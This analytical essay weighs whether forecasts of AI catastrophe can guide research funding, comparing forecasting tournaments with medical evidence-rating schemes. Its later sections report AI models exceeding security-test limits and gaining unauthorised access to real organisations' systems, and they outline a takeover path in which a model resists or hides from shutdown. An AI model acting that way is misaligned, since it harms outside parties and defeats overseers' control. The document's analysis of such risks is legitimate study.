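Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two sides. They think this is better explained by participants looking for evidence that confirmed their views than by participants weighing clues impartially. People very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's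 *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames", and another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly.

Selection is a more serious problem. Commenters on the announcement quoted figures from the full report showing that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement treats AI risk as one of the world's most important problems. People who already worry about extinction are presumably more willing to spend months arguing about it, so the 3% may reflect who took part more than what AI experts in general believe. LEAP chose its experts for their prominence, which should help, though people who dislike this sort of forecasting can still decline.

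Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Familiarity with other forecasters' views can improve these scores without any knowledge of AI.

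The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who had mostly formed a view already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That may be right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an expert's answer by a factor of a thousand. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

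### Reference classes, theories and asteroids

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI extinction have no reference class, theory or relevant track record behind them. They concede that a reference class is always partly a matter of choice. The choice is easy for a coin toss, which is almost identical to earlier tosses. Car insurers have to decide which drivers to compare, and their estimates might vary by 20% as a result. The choice is harder in politics, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

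People have suggested estimating the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can depend heavily on which past pattern the forecaster starts from. In spring 2023, in a follow-up to XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks examining why they disagreed. They forecast existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group finished with a median of 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The sceptics tended to start from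 the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Nobody has a way to show which starting point is right.

Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ends civilisation either, but scientists can still estimate its probability. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much energy an impact would need to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

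Suppose, with invented numbers, that impacts of a certain size happen once a year, that each tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer, and that a global catastrophe requires 100 million (10⁸) times the energy. Such an impact should then happen about once in 390,000 (5⁸) years. If each tenfold increase really makes impacts six times rarer, the answer becomes once in about 1.7 million years. That error is substantial, but it is a factor of about four rather than 150, and observing more small impacts would reduce it.

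Extrapolating from small asteroid impacts to large ones works because both come from the same process, but it is not obvious that small and large AI disasters do. Fatal self-driving car crashes are little evidence of whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. Researchers have tried to build theories of AI progress, for example by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids. Even a correct theory of this kind would predict only when such AI arrives, not what it would do.

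One reader of their essay argued that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no baseline. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, and then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. But AI exists only through human effort, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Funders therefore can't tell how much safety work a forecaster who says 10% is assuming. The assumption seems to matter, because in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome fell from 18 to five in a scenario with practical safety measures.

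Much of the first half of E2 therefore holds. Forecasters of AI catastrophe do use evidence, including the behaviour of current systems and analogies with the past, but they cannot calculate a probability from it in the way that physics allows for asteroid impacts.

### What a track record can show about rare events

The remaining justification for a forecast is the forecaster's past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't justify forecasts of rare events, even if skill carries over to new subjects. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G also knows them but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

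A judge can compare forecasters using the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% for an event that occurred gets ln(0.9) = −0.11, and one who said 10% gets ln(0.1) = −2.3.

Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The two forecasters behave differently only on events with a true probability *p* below ε, and those make up a fraction ε of the total. On such an event, an honest report beats the floor by an average of

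*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)).

F's advantage is zero when *p* = ε and rises to about ε as *p* approaches zero. It averages about ε/4 for *p* below the floor. Only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor, so F's average advantage across all events is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 when ε = 0.01.

Luck has a much larger effect. Each forecaster's score varies with the outcome of each event, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1. Over *N* events, the random error in the average score is √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage shows up reliably only when this error is smaller than the advantage, which is proportional to ε², so *N* has to grow in proportion to 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is 100 million, and constant factors make the required number of events larger still. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the advantage is proportional to ε³, so *N* grows with 1/ε⁶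 and reaches about a trillion.

The huge numbers come largely from the design of the comparison, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude from them that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. F and G predict different events, and the floor doesn't affect 99% of them, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between the two forecasters. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. The number falls to about 1,000 if the judge uses only questions on which G forecasts 1%.

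Larger errors are even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the forecaster probably overestimates the probability of such events. By the same reasoning, distinguishing a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 events, which is still many but far fewer than 100 million.

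Nobody has 300 events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for success in forecasting them to mean much, so the scoring problem is mostly the reference-class problem again. WHO could test its food specialists with seed questions because their field has plenty of known quantities. Scoring AI forecasters on volcanic eruptions, coups and bank failures would show whether they exaggerate small probabilities in general, but not whether they understand AI. The test would still be useful, especially given how much the wording of the question affected the public's answers.

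Narayanan and Kapoor also point to an incentive to give high forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% for something that never happens gets only a tiny one. A forecaster unsure which of several probabilities is right gets the best expected score by reporting their average. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% seem equally plausible, the middle value is 0.1%, but the average is about 3.4%, nearly all of it from the highest value. Supporters of I2 could reply that an expected-value calculation needs the average. XPT scored long-range questions differently, using reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters scored this way will copy the published medians from the last tournament, which would make later results look more settled than they are.

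### How forecasters did on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because a good record on earlier milestones is evidence about later ones. Narayanan is also one of LEAP's authors. By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament reports how participants did. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

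| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But forecasts for some other technologies were too optimistic. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

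However, they did no better than two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians did not beat the trend rule. The two rules lead to different forecasts about AI. A forecaster who always predicts no change will predict no AI catastrophe, and will be right every year until one happens. Extending current trends leads to a forecast of much more capable AI, but there is no trend in catastrophes to extend.

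LEAP's forecasts about mathematics provide a more recent test. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September of that year, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About 14 months later, in November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

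An event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so its happening does not by itself make the forecast wrong. Some of the low answers also had little to do with AI, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Many sceptical panellists thought this made the earlier dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Others doubted the technology itself. One specialist wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such creative mathematics "at all", and several thought it would take an entirely new kind of system. The optimists did not show much foresight either, as many of them cited a Google DeepMind statement about a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equations.

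With the four benchmarks, this makes five misses in the same direction. These errors are not independent, because all of them reflect the general pace of AI progress and three are about mathematics. Still, they give a funder good reason to think that forecasters, including the best ones, have expected advances in AI to come later than they did.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

When the Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. The data therefore do not support inferring from the experts' greater accuracy on AI progress that the risk of catastrophe is nearer 12% than 2%.

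This test was weak because it mixed questions about AI benchmarks, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, all covering less than three years. It could easily have missed a real connection between understanding AI and judging its dangers. But the lack of a correlation also means that sceptics cannot settle the matter by citing the superforecasters' general reputation, because the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these questions.

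A better reason to doubt that skill carries over is that the two sides mostly agree about capabilities. In the 2023 study of worried and sceptical forecasters, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, with a median date of 2450 compared with 2045 for the worried group.

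A survey after XPT had a similar result. Among those who replied, the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it.

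The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make a funder take LEAP's rapid scenario more seriously, which could raise the funder's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 from near 2% towards 10%. But the proof doesn't show whether 10% is the right figure for a world of rapid progress. That still depends on judgement about how AI systems in that world would behave and how people would respond.

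### Scoring the steps in between

Defenders of forecasting argue that these numbers can be checked indirectly, because a catastrophe would probably come after other events that forecasters can also assign probabilities to. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good early signs are hard to find. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict others' judgements, including judgements about which early signs matter. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such signs by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They came away with 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views about AI risk.

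In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic gives existential catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign appears, the sceptic will raise the 1% to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 0.41%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%. In 2030, everyone will know whether the sign has appeared, and a judge can score the sceptic's 20% together with forecasts on many similar questions. The sceptic will also have said in advance what would be a reason to worry more, which makes it somewhat harder to explain the evidence away afterwards.

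The worried and sceptical groups spent much of their eight weeks looking for signs that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. Economic effects and most ordinary measures of AI progress were less useful. Discouragingly, one of the most informative signs for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

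The 5% is an average over possible outcomes, so a dramatic result could change people's views much more. The participants also predicted it about themselves, in 2023. Even so, it suggests that by 2030 funders will know far more about which forecasters understand AI progress but only a little more about which are right about catastrophe.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will hardly help to check these forecasts. LEAP's median expert gives a 1% chance of one by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Someone who says 1% and someone who says one in a million both expect no catastrophe by then, so if none happens, the odds favouring the first forecaster over the second should fall by only about 1%.

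Smaller disasters would provide more information. The LEAP panel also forecast whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2035, which implies that experts put the chance by then at about 31%. A funder could learn within a decade whether that is plausible. But panellists mostly expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Physics links small asteroid impacts to large ones, but there is no comparable link between these events and a larger AI catastrophe, so a record of them would be less useful for estimating the larger risk.

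The second half of E2 is therefore partly wrong. Forecasters can be tested on some of the inputs to their probability of an AI catastrophe, although nobody can check the final probability before it matters. A funder can reasonably give less weight to forecasters who refuse to be tested.

### Errors in both directions

Unreliable forecasts do not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think the published numbers are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, worried people may be drawn to forecasting, and in some circles a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. They acknowledge reasons the numbers could be too low but find them less persuasive, and set them aside because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify the high estimates.

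A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They could answer that the direction of an effect is sometimes clearer than its size, but that would still be a judgement about an unprecedented event with no reference class.

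The evidence on bias points in both directions, and there is no obvious way to calculate the net effect. Participant selection and the effect of asking for odds both suggest that the true figures could be far lower than the medians. Forecasters' repeated failure to anticipate AI progress suggests that the true figures could be higher, at least for those who thought the danger was remote because they thought the technology was remote.

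I4 accurately describes what informed people say. Even the sceptics in the 2023 study gave existential catastrophe about 1 chance in 800 by 2100, and some of them did not find that reassuring. One remarked that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". I4 is much weaker evidence of the actual probability, because it rests on the opinions of people who agreed to take part, and there is no tested way to correct those opinions.

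A funder may be able to learn from the forecasters without settling on a probability of catastrophe. The XPT organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on such threats, superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war first and AI second, which suggests that they saw AI as neglected more than as the greatest danger. Participants could only choose among catastrophes, so a health funder can't use their answers to compare AI with asthma.

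## Evidence hierarchies and where a forecast would rank

Under premise E3, a funder gives no weight to evidence that is too weak. Medical researchers have ranked evidence by strength for decades, usually with expert opinion at the bottom. A supporter of exclusion can argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe belong there too, and this is probably right, but it is less clear that evidence at the bottom should count for nothing.

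### From the pyramid to GRADE

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence by how trustworthy they are. In 1979, a Canadian task force on routine health checks put randomised trials first, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Next came studies comparing people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not, then comparisons between times or places, and finally the opinions of respected authorities. In the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2009 ranking, the bottom tier holds both unappraised expert opinion and reasoning from physiology or "first principles". Forecasts of AI catastrophe would rank in this tier, since they consist largely of such opinion and reasoning.

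A simple pyramid ranks studies by type, so a careless trial can outrank a careful study of another type. Many guideline bodies now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* describes it as the standard in guideline development. A panel gives all the evidence on an outcome a single rating of high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts at low, as the McMaster Textbook of Internal Medicine's *GRADE System* explains.

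The panel can then lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one:

- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws in their design or conduct.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the data leave too wide a range of answers.
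- Publication bias: researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished.

Under GRADE, reviewers can raise the rating of evidence from observational studies if the effect is very large, if the effect grows with exposure, or if the likely remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

The rating alone does not determine what to do. The *GRADE Handbook* (2013), edited by Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, gives the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for an inoperable lung cancer. Trials show with high certainty that patients live a few months longer, but the treatment is harsh, so a panel may recommend it only weakly. A panel can also make a strong recommendation on very low-certainty evidence. The handbook calls this separation of evidence from recommendation the defining feature of GRADE. E3 removes the separation by basing the decision on a poor rating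 alone.

### What experts have seen and what they conclude

Expert opinion has no level of its own in GRADE. *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, 2019) argues that the old hierarchies were wrong to treat it as evidence. A surgeon who reports that none of the 100 patients they operated on for prostate cancer died of it is giving expert evidence, but if the surgeon says that the operation works, that is an opinion, which may or may not follow from those cases. The paper recommends that panels collect experts' observations on a structured form, appraise them like any other data and draw their own conclusions.

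For a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare condition in which blood clots form in several organs at once, experts reported how many patients they had seen and how much each treatment seemed to help. The panel treated the answers like a case series, a report on patients with no comparison group, and rated them very low as evidence. It still used them because doctors had to treat these patients and were otherwise relying on fewer cases and their own memories. The GRADE Working Group's *Expert Evidence* (2021) describes another guideline in which panel members' answers drew on a combined 12,000 cases.

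Some evidence about AI is of this observational kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This report counts as expert evidence because it describes observed events, whereas the median LEAP panel expert's forecast of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress is expert opinion.

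In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Colleagues can compare the first judgement with how current models behave, but they can't yet do the same for the worry because nobody has seen the later models.

A guideline panel that followed Schünemann and colleagues would ask AI forecasters for their observations and set aside their percentages. It would receive reports of tests and incidents, none of them about a catastrophe. The doctors treating blood clots had seen the disease, so drawing a conclusion from their cases took fairly little inference. AI forecasters contribute mostly inference. LEAP's experts write down their reasons, so others can criticise that inference, but there are no cases of catastrophe to check it against.

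A guideline panel would also have to ask forecasters to declare conflicts of interest, although a conflict doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Safety researchers may benefit from the funding that a high estimate would justify, and employees of AI companies may benefit if the public thinks the danger is small.

### Grading the claim

A panel grading the claim "AI will cause a catastrophe this century" would need a number, because GRADE applies to estimates. It could use LEAP's 10%. GRADE has no starting level for forecasts. The most generous comparison is with prognosis, the question of how often something will happen to a group of people. GRADE methodologists let studies that simply follow people over time start at high certainty for such questions, so the forecast can start there too.

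The evidence is indirect because the observations concern current AI systems and small harms, while the claim concerns much more capable systems and the death of more than 10% of humanity. The forecasters' track records also come mainly from other subjects. A panel would probably rate this indirectness as very serious and lower the certainty rating by two levels.

Forecasts lose another level for inconsistency. AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of the 2022 tournament, as did the worried and sceptical groups at the end of the 2023 study, and nobody can show whose starting assumptions are right.

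Imprecision lowers the rating by at least one more level. For a guideline, the usual test is whether the decision would change between the two ends of the plausible range. LEAP's medians run from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a catastrophe kills a tenth of Americans, who lose 40 years each, and that the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. Then 2% comes to about 370,000 DALYs a year and 10% to about 1.9 million. In the table that Gillum and colleagues used, that range runs from below AIDS to above lung cancer, and individual forecasts vary far more.

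The forecast has now lost four levels, one more than it takes to fall from high to very low. The panel has not yet considered bias, although about half of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament. None of the reasons for raising a rating applies. LEAP's experts expect faster progress to bring more danger, which slightly resembles a harm that grows with the dose, but this is a pattern in their opinions that nobody has observed in the world.

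So the supporter of exclusion is right about the rating. Guideline Central's *Certainty in the Evidence* explains "very low" as a high likelihood that the true effect is considerably different from the estimate. But the true effect could be higher or lower. If the estimate is 10%, a very low rating means that 0.1% or 40% might be nearer the truth, and it gives no particular reason to plan as if the answer were zero. The panel used the doctors' reports on blood clots even though they got the same rating.

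### Starting from no effect

E3 fits better with another method GBD researchers use, the burden of proof risk function. *The Burden of Proof studies* (Zheng, Afshin and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a deliberately cautious estimate of how much a risk factor raises or lowers the chance of a disease. The researchers pool the published studies and estimate the relative risk at each level of exposure. A relative risk of 1 means exposure makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the risk. Many curves are plausible because of uncertainty, including disagreement between studies. For a harmful factor, the researchers take the curve at the 5th percentile, near the no-effect end of the range. They average its logarithm over typical exposures and convert the result into a star rating.

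Suppose the best estimate of the logarithm is 0.30, a 35% increase in risk, with a standard error of 0.10. The 5th percentile is 0.30 − 1.645 × 0.10 = 0.136, an increase of about 14.5%, which gives a rating of two stars. With a standard error of 0.20, the 5th percentile is −0.029, so the cautious estimate is no increase and the rating drops to one star, even though the best estimate hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues rated 180 pairs of a risk factor and an outcome. The table gives the cut-offs for harmful factors, and those for protective factors are equivalent.

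| Stars | Cautious estimate of the increase in risk | Pairs with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 40 |
| 2 | Up to 15% | 72 |
| 3 | Over 15%, up to 50% | 46 |
| 4 | Over 50%, up to 85% | 14 |
| 5 | Over 85% | 8 |

The link between smoking and lung cancer gets five stars because even the cautious estimate is that smoking roughly doubles the risk. The link between unprocessed red meat and heart disease barely gets two. The best estimate for 100 grams a day is a 12% increase in risk, but the cautious one, averaged over typical diets, is about 1%.

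AI catastrophe has no exposed and unexposed groups to compare, but a funder could apply the same principle to its yearly probability, *p*. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 100% if *p* is zero and about 5% if *p* is 26%. By the usual 5% standard, ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with any yearly probability from zero to about 26%. The value in that range nearest to no effect is zero. The principle would give zero for any harm that has never happened, however many years had passed and however likely the harm really was.

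Using the upper end of the range would be no better, because even a harmless new technology would be assigned a 26% annual risk of disaster after ten years without one. A funder can't tell dangerous new technologies from safe ones using a record with no disasters, and needs some other kind of evidence.

GBD researchers calculate burden from the standard estimates, not the cautious one. *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, part of GBD 2021, presents the cautious estimate as a complement to the standard ones. *Health effects associated with exposure to intimate partner violence against women* describes a cut-off for inclusion. Risk-outcome pairs with one to five stars are eligible for GBD, while a pair gets zero stars if the evidence fails a weaker test that ignores disagreement between studies. This cut-off is a precedent for E3, but a modest one, because a risk can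 enter the burden table even if its cautious estimate shows no effect.

Zheng and colleagues also advise against using the stars the way E3 would. They think individuals can reasonably pay less attention to one-star risks, but that it would be "unwise" for policy-makers to ignore all risks with one or two stars, which make up 62% of the pairs they rated. Some of these risks will turn out to be harmless, but probably not all, so acting against the whole group should improve health on average. This argument applies only partly to AI. A funder working on many unprecedented dangers could use it, but it does not show that any particular danger is real. Unlike those dangers, even one-star risks have been studied in people exposed to them.

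### Treatments and hazards

Supporters of inclusion can object that these hierarchies exist to judge evidence about the effects of treatments and familiar exposures. Researchers can test a drug by giving it to half of a group of patients, but they can't run such a trial for the global effects of advanced AI. No evidence about a new hazard could get a good rating, so a bad rating would reveal little about AI in particular.

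Defenders of E3 can answer that weak evidence doesn't become stronger because nothing better is available. The ratings can also distinguish between unprecedented harms better than the objection implies. The evidence on AI catastrophe rates very low, but a panel could give a higher rating to estimates of the danger from asteroids, because they rest on physics and recorded small impacts and differ from each other much less than the AI forecasts do.

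The objection is stronger when it concerns the purpose of the rating. A panel that recommends a treatment on weak evidence exposes patients to its side effects, so it makes sense to wait for proof. A research funder mainly pays for studies that produce evidence, and weak evidence is often a reason to fund more of them. GRADE allows a panel to recommend a treatment only in research, and Zheng and colleagues call for more studies of risks with low star ratings. This supports using a forecast as a reason to fund research, but not entering it in the same table as the burden estimate for asthma.

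Thousands of subjects have weak evidence, and a funder can't pay for research on all of them, so it has to ask which uncertainties matter and whether research could reduce them. The participants in the 2023 study expected even good warning signs to resolve little of their disagreement. Experiments on how AI systems acquire goals might resolve more of it, but nobody has done them yet.

### When GRADE panels act on weak evidence

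GRADE panels sometimes make strong recommendations despite low or very low certainty in the evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* discourages this in general but allows it in five situations in which the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* takes the list from a 2013 article by Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues. One is a life-threatening situation in which weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps. The example is a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, who is bleeding inside the skull. Doctors should give plasma or vitamin K to restore clotting, even though the evidence of benefit is poor.

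An AI catastrophe would certainly threaten life, but the comparison with a bleeding patient is limited because more is uncertain. Doctors treating the patient know the emergency is real and are unsure only about the treatment. With AI, the emergency is itself uncertain, and nobody has shown that a given amount of alignment research makes a catastrophe less likely.

Another situation on the list is closer to the AI case because the harm is the uncertain part. Good evidence shows a modest benefit, and weak evidence suggests a possible catastrophic harm. Testosterone, for example, can improve muscle strength and bone density, but weak evidence suggests that it may make prostate cancer worse, so a panel can recommend strongly against it for men with that cancer. However, the recommendation is to withhold a treatment, which resembles a limit on building AI more than a research grant. Many people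 would also deny that AI's benefits are modest.

The test of regret is more useful to a funder than either analogy. A small programme that proved unnecessary would displace some research on other subjects. Ranking AI catastrophe level with lung cancer in a burden table could displace far more. GRADE therefore gives some support for modest action on weak evidence and very little for large transfers, unless the size of the harm justifies a lower standard of proof.

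### Evidence of mechanism

The Oxford ranking places reasoning about mechanisms in the bottom tier, alongside opinion. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that such reasoning should count for more. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing a cause in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Researchers had both for smoking, as population studies linked it to lung cancer and tobacco tar produced tumours in mice.

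The thesis is a problem for a ranking that puts all evidence of mechanisms last, but it gives little support to forecasts of AI catastrophe. This is because it requires both kinds of evidence, and there can be no data on how often AI causes catastrophes until it has caused some.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, goes further by letting strong evidence of mechanism raise a substance's classification. Its expert groups assess this evidence alongside studies of people and animals. Benzo[a]pyrene, for example, is a chemical in soot and tobacco smoke. People always encounter it mixed with other chemicals, so no study has isolated its effect on human cancer. IARC still puts it in Group 1, the substances that definitely cause cancer in humans, because it causes tumours in many animals and damages DNA in exposed people in a way that explains those tumours. Zheng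 and colleagues' burden of proof method could not support this classification because it has no direct way to include animal studies or chemical experiments.

An IARC classification covers whether something can cause cancer, but it does not give a probability or measure how much cancer the thing causes. Tobacco and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking kills far more people. An equivalent classification for AI would be that it can cause a catastrophe. That might justify a qualitative warning but would not supply the number that I4 needs.

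Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible mechanisms. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested the drugs on patients whose extra heartbeats they suppressed. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Each step in the reasoning had evidence behind it, but the drugs also disturbed the heart in other ways.

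For decades, many experts gave parents similarly bad advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Studies later showed that front-sleeping greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death. Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a systematic review of the evidence available in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK alone.

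Evidence about mechanisms can also wrongly suggest harm. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder tumours in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning on products containing it. Researchers then found that the tumours depend on crystals that form in rat urine but not in human urine. IARC downgraded its classification of saccharin in 1999, and Congress dropped the warning requirement a year later. Better evidence about the mechanism corrected the mistake, which is some reason to study mechanisms even when they prove little at first.

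### The mechanism for AI catastrophe

In the usual account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, training gives a system a goal that differs from the intended one. The system becomes capable enough to realise that people would stop it, and resists or hides. It then gains the means to kill on an enormous scale, and nobody stops it in time.

Researchers have observed the first step in simple systems, such as the video-game model that headed right instead of looking for the coin. There is also some evidence that current systems overstep the limits people set for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. But the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the cases are stronger evidence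 of poor containment than of a hostile goal. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Nobody has observed the last steps, whereas researchers studying benzo[a]pyrene observed the whole process through to a tumour, at least in animals.

The companies' own risk assessments are the most detailed attempts to examine the early steps. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It also lists ways these claims could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

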